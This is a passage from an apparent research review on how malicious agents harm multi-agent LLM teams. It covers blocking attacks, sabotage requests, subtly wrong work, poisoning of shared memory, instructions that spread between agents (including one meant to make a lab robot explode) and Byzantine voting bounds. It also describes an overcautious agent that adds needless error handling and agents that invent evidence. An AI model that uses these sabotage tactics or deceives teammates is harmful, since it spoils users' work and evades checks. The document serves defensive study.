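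CORBA's advantage was clearer when each agent could message only some of the others. The researchers tested five such topologies: a chain, a ring, a tree, a star and a random arrangement. CORBA blocked more agents than the simpler attack in all 20 combinations of model and topology, stopping between 57 and 98 per cent of them. It spread fastest in the star, where one central agent links all the others, and blocked 92 to 98 per cent of agents in about four turns. A centralised team has the same shape, with the orchestrator in the middle.

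The researchers counted blocked agents in open-ended conversations, so their results show how far the attack spread but not how long it would delay a shared task. The models are also several generations old. An agent that keeps giving the same useless response is easier to notice than one that asks for a plausible second check. A user who noticed the repetition could restart the task and lose only the time already spent, unless the message remained in the agents' memories.

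### When a delay counts as a security failure

Yang and colleagues sorted the attacks they reviewed into eight recurring paths, and rated the evidence as sparse for the one that denies service to agents through shared resources. CORBA is the only study they cite as direct evidence, although they list two newer works as emerging evidence. There is much more research on how malicious messages spread and how a malicious agent can sway a group decision.

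The gap depends partly on what Yang and colleagues count as an availability failure. An attack must use shared communication, computing or control resources to degrade the service that other participants receive. They exclude "ordinary latency", lower accuracy and loss of efficiency. By that standard, extra tokens alone don't show that the overcautious agent in Xie and colleagues' experiment caused a security failure. The OverServe and Clawdrain results don't fill the gap either, because the extra work did not come from interaction between agents.

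The exclusion is reasonable because agents are often slow, and counting every delay as a security failure would also count every badly planned task. But the rule works poorly for sabotage requests, because an attacker can deliberately cause a delay of ordinary length. Excluding all such delays would leave out the attacks that are hardest to recognise.

Yang and colleagues accept that a change in a system's behaviour can be a security failure if it violates a property that someone has said the system must protect. A deadline could be such a property. If a request adds ten needless minutes of data work and the report is ready after 28 minutes, it meets a 30-minute deadline but misses a 25-minute one. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about a driverless car that detects a pedestrian one second late. The consequences depend on how far ahead the car plans and what it does when information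 arrives late.

A convincing test would give a team of agents a real task and a deadline, add a malicious member, and measure how often the team finished late. The CORBA paper and Xie and colleagues both studied teams, but they reported tokens, blocked agents and turns rather than elapsed time. The OverServe and Clawdrain papers measured elapsed time, but only for single agents.

*Beyond Max Tokens* offers some evidence that the attack slows other work on the same computer. When the researchers ran a harmless workload during the attack, the workload's speed fell by about half on average, and in one case from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens per second. The long chains of calls filled much of the memory that the computer needed for other conversations. Peak use of that memory was typically below 1 per cent under normal conditions, but the attack raised it to between 35 and 74 per cent.

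Slack would offer little protection against this kind of slowdown. If the research and data agents shared a computer, an attack on the data agent could also slow the research. At half speed, the research might take 20 minutes instead of 10. But the experiment ran 25 requests at a time, so one malicious agent in a team of four would probably have a much smaller effect.

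## How sabotage requests worsen the result

A malicious agent can also let a task finish on time but spoil the result. It can seem helpful throughout, because agents on a team normally advise each other on how to do the work. Suppose the user in the report example wants to know why a company's sales fell last year, and the writing agent is malicious.

The agent could press the orchestrator to rely only on the company's own annual report, arguing that it is the safest source. That choice is defensible, but a report that also used independent data would be better. The agent could keep asking for research on how the company might win customers back, until the team is answering a question the user never asked. It could mention, as if it were common knowledge, that analysts blame a strike that never happened. Or it could write the report as asked but include a few wrong figures.

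Wrong figures in an agent's results can spread damage in the same way as a sabotage request, because other agents may base their own requests on them.

### Misleading advice

Xie and colleagues tested agents that pressed for an inferior solution (suboptimal fixation), shifted the group to a different question (reframing misalignment) or presented a false claim as settled (fake injection). In one of their examples, an agent keeps urging caution until the team's program is full of needless error handling. The program works, but it is inefficient and hard to maintain. In another, an agent recommends a software library that doesn't exist. The team adopts it without checking, and the finished program fails.

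The set-up was the same as for the overcautious agent described earlier. The peer-to-peer team had the largest falls in accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its accuracy fell from 84 per cent to 55 per cent when the agent made false claims, and to 51 per cent when it shifted the question. The table gives the average fall across all six test sets, in percentage points.

| | Peer-to-peer | Centralised | Layered |
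|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Different question | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| False claim | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |

Pressing for an inferior solution did about the same damage in every topology, but false claims did twice as much damage in the peer-to-peer team as in the centralised one. Xie and colleagues suggest that false claims spread easily when agents discuss a problem as equals, whereas in a centralised team the coordinator controls the planning, which limits the spread of any one worker's claim.

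In the paper's own results, the layered team's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 94 per cent to 73 with false claims and to 69 with a changed question. Averaged over the three attacks, the centralised team lost the least accuracy. These results don't support the paper's description of the layered team as very robust, or its claim that the team's accuracy on arithmetic stayed high under every attack.

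Xie and colleagues conclude that performance falls more on open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice questions. The average drops for each type of task show that this is true of false claims and changed questions, but not of inferior solutions.

| | Multiple choice | Arithmetic | Programs and biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | 13.3 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Different question | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
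| False claim | 7.5 | 16.7 | 16.2 |

A multiple-choice question limits how far a misled team can stray. If the discussion drifts to another question, the answer to that question probably isn't among the options, which may bring the team back to the original one. A false claim does no harm unless it changes which option the team picks. Programs and biographies don't have these limits, so an invented fact can go straight into a biography, and one misread requirement can make a program fail its tests.

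Multiple-choice questions make it easier for a malicious agent to promote an inferior answer because they supply several plausible wrong answers to defend, all of which score zero. But a poorly written program can still pass its tests. The average fall of 4.8 points probably understates the harm because the tests don't check whether a program is slow or hard to maintain.

Monitoring token use would not have revealed these attacks. The false claims that reduced the peer-to-peer team's HumanEval accuracy to 55 per cent raised its token use by only 2 per cent. In the layered team, changing the question reduced token use on five of the six test sets.

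Sabotage does less damage when the questions are easy. Osimi and Khoriaty gave school science questions to teams of GPT-4o-mini agents in which honest agents outnumbered saboteurs by one. Accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points. An agent working alone answered 90 per cent of these questions correctly, so the honest agents usually did not need advice from their teammates.

### Subtly wrong work

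Huang and colleagues, who studied agents that return wrong work, call the two methods mentioned earlier AutoTransform and AutoInject. AutoTransform uses a language model to identify an agent's task, list ways to get it wrong without other agents noticing, and rewrite the agent's profile to include those errors alongside its normal duties. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages on their way to other agents. By default, it puts errors in a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

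Each of the six systems had one faulty agent. The four tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems with hidden traps, translating sentences that require common sense, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The table shows how far the systems' scores fell on a 0-to-100 scale, averaged over both kinds of error and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Structure | Systems | Fall in score |
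|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: one agent oversees others that confer | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues report these figures as percentages, but they are points on the scale. For example, the linear systems scored about 61 without errors and 38 with them.

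One faulty agent more than cancelled the benefit of working as a team. With GPT-4o, the teams averaged 66 points, while a single honest agent averaged 60. A faulty member lowered the teams' average to 57 with AutoInject and 50 with AutoTransform.

Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 points, and least in translation, by 4.7. Translation is at least as open-ended as programming, so open-endedness alone doesn't explain the difference. The exactness a task requires also seems to matter, because one wrong number can make a program fail completely, while a translation with one poor phrase still earns most of its marks. In a separate trial, a team with a faulty programmer built a version of the game Snake that ran, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed, and pressing the left arrow could send it upwards.

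Errors did the most harm when the code still ran. With GPT-3.5, code that ran but did the wrong thing reduced the average programming score from 65 to 39, while syntax errors reduced it to 48. Self-collaboration, which uses a compiler to reject code with syntax errors, lost less than 1 point to those errors but 35 points to code that ran and did the wrong thing. The agents also gave more weight to words than to code, so a comment claiming that a bug was fixed could lead a system to accept code that still contained it.

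### Why some errors get past a checker

A team can add a checker, but even a good one will often miss something when there are many small errors. Suppose the writing agent puts ten errors in the report, and the checking agent catches each one 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 per cent.

In the other 89 per cent of cases, at least one error reaches the user, and the average report still contains two. To catch all ten errors in 90 per cent of reports, the checker would have to catch each one about 99 per cent of the time. Adding an equally good and fully independent second checker would raise the chance of catching all ten from 11 to 66 per cent. Two checkers that run on the same model would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

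An honest agent's errors may be roughly independent, but an attacker can choose errors the checker is likely to miss. If the checker verifies sums but never opens the sources, the attacker can misquote a source, and the checker's 80 per cent record offers no protection.

### How well simulated faults represent sabotage

The experiments by Huang and colleagues may understate what a deliberate attacker could do, because an attacker would avoid obvious errors. AutoInject inserts errors without regard to whether the other agents are likely to notice them. Some were so obvious that other agents demanded a correction, and the corrected version also fixed existing mistakes, which improved the result. In one test, raising the share of wrong lines in a message from 40 to 60 per cent improved the scores of three of the six systems, because the errors became easier to notice.

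AutoTransform is closer to sabotage because it is designed to cause errors that other agents won't notice. On GPT-3.5, it did about as much harm as AutoInject, partly because the faulty agents tended to lose track of their instructions to make errors. Agents running on GPT-4o, a more capable model, followed those instructions better, and AutoTransform lowered scores by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 11.3 for AutoInject.

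By default, AutoInject corrupts every message the faulty agent sends, which an attacker might consider too risky. The average programming score on GPT-3.5 fell from 64.7 to 60.6 when it corrupted one message in five, to 52.9 when it corrupted two in five, and to 39.2 when it corrupted every message. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time may have to accept doing less damage to each task.

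### When a hierarchy helps

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems. The results of Xie and colleagues only partly support this. Their centralised team lost less accuracy than their peer-to-peer team, but so did their layered team, by a smaller margin. The two studies also label systems differently. In the layered team, an analyst divides the problem, solvers work on the parts, and a validator combines and checks the answers. This arrangement has much in common with the linear systems that did worst in the study by Huang and colleagues.

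The ranking by Huang and colleagues also rests on very few systems. Self-collaboration and SPP did only programming, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT was the only linear system and CAMEL the only flat one. The faulty agent's job also varied, from the engineer who wrote the code in MetaGPT to one of two debaters who argued before a judge in MAD. The researchers credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same work. But a judge can compare versions only if a second worker has produced one, so the second worker may matter as much as the judge.

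Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found nearly the opposite ranking. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks and made messages late, incomplete, corrupted or lost, with no attacker involved. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones.

Most of the flat teams' advantage arose when agents handed evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In a flat team, that agent could often get the evidence another way, which is impossible in a hierarchy where all of it arrives through one worker. Having more than one source may also explain why MAD did well in the earlier study, since its judge hears from two debaters.

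Zhou and colleagues also found that missing evidence is easy to overlook. When a message arrived with content missing and the task failed, 76.2 per cent of cases showed no immediate sign of trouble. A malicious research agent that left the same evidence out of its notes would presumably be just as hard to notice.

A hierarchy offers much less protection if the attacker controls the agent at the top. Xie and colleagues expect a compromised coordinator to make a centralised team highly vulnerable, although they give no separate results for one. Huang and colleagues compared roles and found lower programming scores when the faulty agent was the one directing the work. In MetaGPT, the score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who decides what the engineer should build. In CAMEL, it was 29.3 when the agent that follows instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the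 agent that gives instructions was faulty.

They also tested two faulty agents at once in AgentVerse on the maths problems. With AutoTransform, accuracy was 14 per cent when the solver and the critic were faulty, but 2 per cent when the solver and the planner were. With AutoInject, the figures were 14 and 12 per cent. There were only 50 questions, so the AutoTransform difference is seven correct answers against one, and the AutoInject difference is a single question.

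Nöther, Singla and Radanovič (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms*, found a larger difference between roles, although they measured harmful actions rather than accuracy. One agent tried to talk the others into actions such as deleting files or adding false statements to an article. In a simulated software company, the agent acting as chief executive succeeded with the programmer in 83 per cent of attempts, while the code reviewer and the tester each succeeded in 28 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because planners normally delegate, whereas a strange request from a specialist is unexpected. *ACIArena* (2026) reports a similar pattern in debates about maths problems, where compromising the agent that combined the debaters' answers usually did the most harm.

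### Good work first, bad advice later

Some systems keep a shared memory of tasks the team has completed successfully and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) describes how a malicious agent can exploit this memory without direct access to it. The agent helps the team answer a question correctly but adds a false remark that matters only for some later question. Because the team's answer is right, the system saves the whole discussion. When the later question comes up, the system presents that discussion as an example of past success, and the remark can lead honest agents to a wrong answer of the attacker's choice.

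In the main experiment, three agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano debated multiple-choice questions and voted on the answers. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer to the wrong one the attacker wanted.

| | General reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes the false claim in the debate, with nothing in memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
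| False remark in memory, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| False remark in memory, attacker draws attention to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The same claim did far more harm when it came from memory. Honest agents could dispute a colleague's claim, but they gave more weight to a record of the team's past success. In one medical case, an honest agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer and then followed the record instead. As Ahn and Chang point out, a successful outcome confirms the team's final answer but not every statement made in reaching it.

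The attack was least successful on reasoning questions, where the agents could work out the answer themselves. It also did worse against G-Memory, a system that retrieves more selectively, with success rates between 22 and 40 per cent, mainly because the false remarks reached the later debate less often.

The attacker had large advantages in this experiment. It knew the later question in advance and had up to three chances to plant the remark. A real attacker would often have to guess what the team would do next, although a recurring job such as a monthly sales report would make guessing easy. Ahn and Chang also ran each condition only once, with 100 questions from each test set.

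Removing the malicious agent doesn't repair the damage, because the saved record can still mislead the team. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that returning a system to a safe earlier state is much harder once shared memory and topology are involved.

### Tests on newer models

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their attacks, and Nöther and colleagues tested no models newer than the generation of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They repeated parts of their study on Llama 3.1 and o1-mini, which are also old, and again found that hierarchical systems were the most resilient.

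Ahn and Chang came nearest to a replication on a 2026 model when they ran a version of AutoTransform on gpt-5.4-nano to compare it with their own attack. In this version, the faulty agent also tried to lead the team to a particular wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 72 on MMLU-Pro, from 83 to 71 on TruthfulQA and from 67 to 63 on MedMCQA, although the fall on MedMCQA is small enough to be chance. The 11-point fall on MMLU-Pro is close to the 12 points that Xie and colleagues' peer-to-peer team lost on the same test set when an agent pressed for an inferior answer.

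On MMLU-Pro, the faulty agent got the team to choose its preferred wrong answer on only 3.6 per cent of the questions the team would otherwise have answered correctly. It caused the team to fail much more often than that, though some of those failures may come from the scoring, which counted a vote with no majority as wrong.

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested false claims on larger models, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agents that arranged meetings for different people. A faulty agent falsely told another agent that a meeting in the other agent's calendar had been cancelled, which would free the time the faulty agent wanted. Honest agents accepted this as enough reason to change their commitments, sometimes after recognising that nobody had verified it.

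The models refused direct requests to lie, but a malicious user could present false information to an agent as fact, and the agent would pass it on. The deception worked less often when one of the agents ran on Opus 4.8. Chugh and colleagues think this is probably because they had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, and they expect that more work would raise its success against Opus. Neither their experiment nor Ahn and Chang's included programming, where the older models lost most, or used an orchestrator.

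## Whether more agents mean a greater threat

It seems natural that a larger team of agents should face a greater threat from malicious ones. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Every added agent is one more that an attacker may have compromised.
2. Every added agent opens new channels for sabotage requests.
3. A compromise can spread from one agent to others.
4. One compromised agent is enough to harm the shared task.

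The claims about compromised agents and channels follow mostly from arithmetic, but those about spread and harm depend on how a team divides its work. In some teams, adding agents makes the task safer.

### Compromised agents and channels

Let p be the chance that any one agent is compromised. If the chances are independent, all n agents in a team are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

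1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The number of one-way channels depends on the topology. There are n(n − 1) if every agent can message every other, but only 2(n − 1) if each worker exchanges messages solely with an orchestrator. The table uses p = 1 per cent.

| Agents | Chance that at least one is compromised | Channels among peers | Channels around an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2,450 | 98 |
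| 500 | 99.3% | 249,500 | 998 |

The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and changing it changes the results considerably. If each of 500 agents ran on a model drawn at random from the models Ali and Case first scanned, of which about one in 2,600 was malicious, the chance of at least one malicious model would be about 18 per cent. The formula also does not hold for agents that share a model, since one backdoor would compromise all of them at once.

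More channels increase the threat only if a malicious agent can use them. In a team of 50 peers, one malicious agent can message the other 49 directly. A malicious worker under an orchestrator can message only the orchestrator, however many workers the team has. But the orchestrator can message every worker, so a deceived or compromised orchestrator can misdirect more agents in a larger team.

With extra channels, a needless message also wastes more tokens, but these make up a smaller share of what the team reads. Suppose each agent in a team of peers writes one message of 1,000 tokens and reads everyone else's. Five agents read 20,000 tokens in total, and one more message of the same length adds 4,000, or 20 per cent. Fifty agents read 2.45 million tokens, and the extra message adds 49,000, which is about 12 times as many as in the smaller team but an increase of only 2 per cent.

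### Spread from one agent to another

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a safety consultant and a robot technician. Once the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager, who had authority over the others, or to the technician, who would probably have obeyed without passing it on.

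In one run, the safety consultant passed the instruction to a coding agent, which passed it to the manager. The manager then told the technician to get the robot ready and follow the safety procedures agreed with the consultant. Each agent had reworded the message, so the technician received what looked like a routine order.

Without defences, 42 of 180 runs ended in an explosion. Eighteen of these were among the 36 runs with GPT-4o-mini, while the other four OpenAI models had between 5 and 7 each. All five models are old. Every run used seven agents, so the experiment shows that an instruction can spread through a team, but not that it spreads further in a larger one.

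Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. In one attack, the researchers sent an agent a message framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data about its user's account and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice.

The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first one and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. By then it had caused more than 100 calls to language models, charged to the affected agents' users, and may have kept the agents from other work. With only six agents, this part of the test doesn't show that a message could take over the whole platform.

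The attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. The agent that wrote the post also wrote 108 of the comments.

Resistance spread too. One agent wrote a statement about protecting privacy, and others later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research did not repeat the tests on a smaller platform, so the results don't show whether a larger population helps the attacker more than it helps the defenders.

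### When spread depends on the size of the team

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, which here means the average number of other agents that one infected agent goes on to infect. If an infected agent contacts c others and each contact succeeds with probability q, then

R = c × q.

When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 1 / (1 − R) agents on average, even in a very large team. An R of 0.8 gives an average of five. When R is above 1, the outbreak can grow until few uninfected agents remain.

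If each agent forwards a message to only one other, R can't exceed 1. Microsoft's relay message worked this way, so it kept moving without multiplying. If every agent broadcasts to every other, c is n − 1, so it grows with the team. With a 5 per cent chance of success per contact, R is 0.2 in a team of five and 2.45 in a team of 50. Adding peers can therefore turn a compromise that would have died out into one that spreads. This strongly supports the argument that more agents mean a greater threat.

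*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a self-spreading attack might move through a large population of agents. Its model assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and that people or software clear 5 per cent of infections per cycle. Using success rates from experiments, the model gives a reproduction number between 21 and 32, which implies that the infected share of agents eventually settles at 95 to 97 per cent. That share is the same for 100 agents as for 100,000 because the number of contacts per agent is fixed. The projection is based on small experiments, not on an observed outbreak of that size.

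Outbreaks in simulations have grown more slowly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked attacks that spread through files and other work that agents share. A few agents caused most of the infections, and R, the average number of new infections caused by each infected agent, fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. Total infections grew roughly linearly.

An attack can also weaken as it spreads. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that agents save in their own files and try to pass on, and measured the chance of infection at each step along a chain. In one example, that chance was about 16 per cent at the third step. At that rate, an agent would have to contact at least seven others to keep R above 1. CORBA, the blocking attack described earlier, generally stopped a smaller share of agents in teams of ten than in teams of three.

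### Whether one compromised agent is enough

One compromised agent can ruin a task that depends on its work. In the report example, a false set of figures from the data agent may be enough to spoil the report. But if five agents prepare the figures separately and the orchestrator takes the majority answer, an attacker needs three of them. With p = 1 per cent, the chance that at least three of five are compromised is

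10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001 per cent.

The same team has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one compromised agent. Adding agents raises the risk in one design and lowers it in the other.

| Agents | Chance of harm if any one can cause it | Chance of harm if it takes a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |

The threat therefore depends on whether added agents do separate parts of the task or repeat one another's work. If 20 agents each do a different essential part, the chance that a compromised agent does at least one part is 18.2 per cent. If they instead form four groups of five, with each group voting on one part, the chance that attackers control the vote in at least one group is about 0.004 per cent. The second arrangement requires agents to do each part of the work five times.

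*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) tested an attack on systems that assign each part of a task to a group of agents and combine the group's answers. When the attacked group had only one agent, the attack always succeeded because the system used that agent's answer directly.

The low figure for voting also depends on a trustworthy orchestrator. If the orchestrator has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the total risk is about 1 per cent, however many workers vote. Adding voters then costs money but barely improves safety.

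Voting also protects against attacks on the group's answer better than against unauthorised actions, since an agent that can act through a tool may not have to win a vote first. *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that debate a question, compared attacks with different goals while keeping the number of compromised agents the same. Attacks aimed at the group's answer succeeded 28.3 per cent of the time. Attacks that sought an unauthorised action succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the action was to read something and 96 per cent when it was to write something.

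The risk of delay depends on when the orchestrator stops waiting for answers. If it waits for all five, one silent agent can hold up the task, so the risk is 4.9 per cent even though the vote itself is safe. If it moves on as soon as three answers match, and the honest agents agree with one another, an attacker needs three silent agents to block the task.

All these calculations assume that the attacker can't choose how many agents join. Microsoft's researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names on the platform. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many victims complied, and one sent details of its private conversations after hearing from all three within eight seconds. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a claim to tolerate a certain fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system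 controls who counts as a member.

### Random failures and deliberate sabotage

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, found that teams became more resilient as they gained agents and links. They built 30 teams with randomly arranged links and asked them to supply valid chess moves. In every round of discussion, each agent had a fixed chance, e, of giving a random answer, and the researchers raised e in steps from 0 to 1. They defined resilience as

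(1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(e) de,

where F(e) is the team's accuracy at error rate e. A team that scores 80 per cent without errors and averages 60 per cent across all the error rates has a resilience of 0.75.

This result goes against the argument from number, but only for random failures. An agent that fails at random may give a good answer in the next round. It doesn't time its errors to do the most damage, defend its answer or ask other agents for extra work.

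Random errors also tend to differ from one another. For example, seven agents might vote on a question with one right answer and nine wrong ones. If three answer correctly and the other four each pick a wrong answer at random, the right answer still gets the most votes about 95 per cent of the time, because the wrong votes are usually scattered. If an attacker controls those four and has them all choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins every time.

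### The one-third bound

A Byzantine participant may do anything, including lie or send different messages to different peers. The classical result is that a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. For f Byzantine members in a group of n,

n > 3f.

A group of three agents can't cope with even one malicious member. If A tells B to start, but C reports to B that A said to wait, B can't tell whether A sent different orders or C is lying.

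In a group of n members, of which up to f are Byzantine, an honest member must be able to decide after n − f replies, because the other f members may never answer. The missing replies may come from members that are honest but slow, in which case f of the replies it has received could be lies. The n − 2f true replies must outnumber the f lies, so n must be greater than 3f. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members but not three, an example Yang and colleagues also use.

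The bound is stricter than the majority rule for the report because it covers groups with no trusted orchestrator to collect the votes. It limits the share of malicious agents rather than their number, so larger groups are less likely to break it if p stays the same. With p = 1 per cent, the chance of breaking the bound is about 0.06 per cent in a group of four, 0.003 per cent in a group of seven and 0.0002 per cent in a group of ten.

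The guarantee applies to programs that follow a suitable set of rules exactly, which language models may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number. Any number would do, provided an honest agent had proposed it at the start. Without any malicious agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen.

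Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced the chance of agreement. The attack worked mainly by delaying the task, since most failures came from running out of time and the honest agents rarely settled on a bad number. The stopping rule may have helped the attackers, because two-thirds of all agents had to vote to stop. If four malicious agents held out, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. The experiment used only two fairly small models and one attack strategy.

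*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found that agents could fail to agree even when the group was large enough to satisfy the classical bound. Agreement returned when ordinary software used a classical method to discard extreme proposals before each agent updated its own. The extra honest agents helped only when the system had a reliable way to combine their proposals.

### Correct results with six malicious agents out of seven

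*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents reached correct results even when six were malicious. If this result held for real attackers, the share of malicious agents would hardly matter.

But the "malicious" agents in the first tests were weaker models, such as six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in a group with one GPT-4o-mini. They made more mistakes but weren't trying to deceive anyone. On school maths problems, 63 to 71 per cent of the agents' first answers were right, depending on the topology. If all six weak agents had been wrong, at most one answer in seven (14.3 per cent) would have been right. On average, more than three of the six must have started with the right answer.

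Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent states its own confidence. With six weak agents out of seven, the groups got 90 to 100 per cent of the maths problems right, but only 20 to 40 per cent of the questions about safe behaviour.

In another version, a small classifier estimates confidence from each model's internal values as it answers. Only one agent in seven started with the right answer, yet the groups answered every question in both sets correctly. This is better evidence, but each set had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. Ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. The method also needs access to the internal values of every agent's model, and an attacker who runs their own agent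 could refuse that access or fake the values.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the version based on stated confidence in groups of four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary. The adversary gave wrong answers and always claimed complete confidence. When every agent could message every other, the method got 5 of 30 common-sense questions right. The single adversary did far more harm to the method on these questions than six weak models had done on the maths problems.

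Lee and colleagues proposed a different method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' stated confidence. The agent discards up to a set number of the lowest-scoring answers and uses the rest to revise its own. With the same mix of agents, the groups got 25 of the 30 questions right. On 100 harder maths problems, they got 80 per cent right, compared with 43 per cent for the earlier method.

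These results don't contradict the one-third bound, because members in the classical problem can judge a proposal only by who supports it. An agent that can check a calculation can also judge the proposal itself, so a single correct argument may persuade a group in which most members are wrong. Lee and colleagues limit their method to tasks with objectively verifiable answers.

A sabotage request often falls outside that limit. When an agent asks for a second source, the agent scoring the request may have no correct answer to compare it with and may have to judge whether the check is worth the extra work. An agent that scores maths answers well may be much worse at scoring requests.

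### Experiments that changed the size of the team

*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) tested an attack that manipulates one agent to mislead a group. The attack became less effective as the researchers added agents, which they attribute to stronger majority voting. But when they kept one-third of the agents on the targeted model and increased the total from 3 to 15, the attack became more effective. A third of the agents can't win a majority vote alone, so the attack presumably also changed other agents' votes.

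*Persuasion from Within* (2026) trained an agent to sway group discussions and then placed it among four to eight honest agents without further training. The paper reports that the attack still worked in the larger groups. More time for discussion didn't solve the problem either. With a limit of 50 rounds, groups with the attacker took 9 to 14 more rounds than groups without it. That would delay a shared task even if the group eventually reached a good answer.

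Size also affects how well honest teams work, though not always in the same direction. Berdoz and colleagues found that agreement was harder in the larger groups they tested. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), however, accuracy generally rose as the number of honest agents debating a question increased from two to six. A larger team could therefore lose more accuracy under attack than a smaller one and still perform better, for example if it fell from 90 to 70 per cent while the smaller team fell from 70 to 60.

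### What a fair test of size must compare

Yang and colleagues sort security effects into three types by how much they depend on interaction between agents. An inherited effect stays much the same when researchers remove the links between agents. An amplified effect can occur without the links, but interaction makes it larger or more likely. A composition-induced effect is created by interaction and disappears without it.

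All three can happen in the report example. If a compromised data agent wastes tokens on its own searches, the waste is inherited. If it sends the results to every other agent, the extra reading amplifies the waste. If three individually harmless requests delay the report only because they arrive together, the delay comes from their interaction.

To separate these effects, a test could compare how much harm rises from 5 to 50 agents when the agents are connected and when they do the same work without exchanging messages. If harm rises tenfold in both cases, the larger team has only given attackers more targets. If it rises more among connected agents, interaction has amplified the harm. This test doesn't work for attacks that require a group, such as rigging a vote. For those, Yang and colleagues want comparisons that keep the relationship between the agents intact.

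Researchers also need to compare each team with an honest team of the same size, and to decide how the number of attackers changes as the team grows. Keeping one attacker tests whether extra honest agents dilute its influence, while keeping a fixed share of attackers tests whether a coalition becomes stronger. Giving every agent the same chance of compromise comes closest to the argument from number, because some teams then contain no attacker and others contain several. None of the size comparisons described here used this method.

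A team's size is also hard to change on its own. Yang and colleagues warn that changing a system's design often alters its topology, shared memory and permissions at once. A team of 50 may have more tools, longer discussions and a busier orchestrator than a team of five, any of which could affect how much harm an attacker can do. A fair test would keep these constant where possible and include two kinds of larger team, one in which the added agents take on new parts of the task and one in which they repeat existing parts. It would measure finishing time as well as accuracy, since a team that reaches the right answer by voting may still finish late.

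## Whether a more diverse set of agents raises or lowers the threat

A majority vote protects a task only if the voters can fail separately. Five agents that run on one model share any backdoor in that model, so an attacker who has compromised one has compromised all five. Giving each agent a different model makes it harder for an attacker to take over the whole team, but easier to compromise at least one agent, because the operator has to trust five models instead of one.

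### Four kinds of diversity

A team can be diverse in its models, its suppliers, its tools and protocols, or its roles and privileges.

| | Uniform team | Diverse team |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every agent runs on the same model | The writing agent and the checking agent run on different models |
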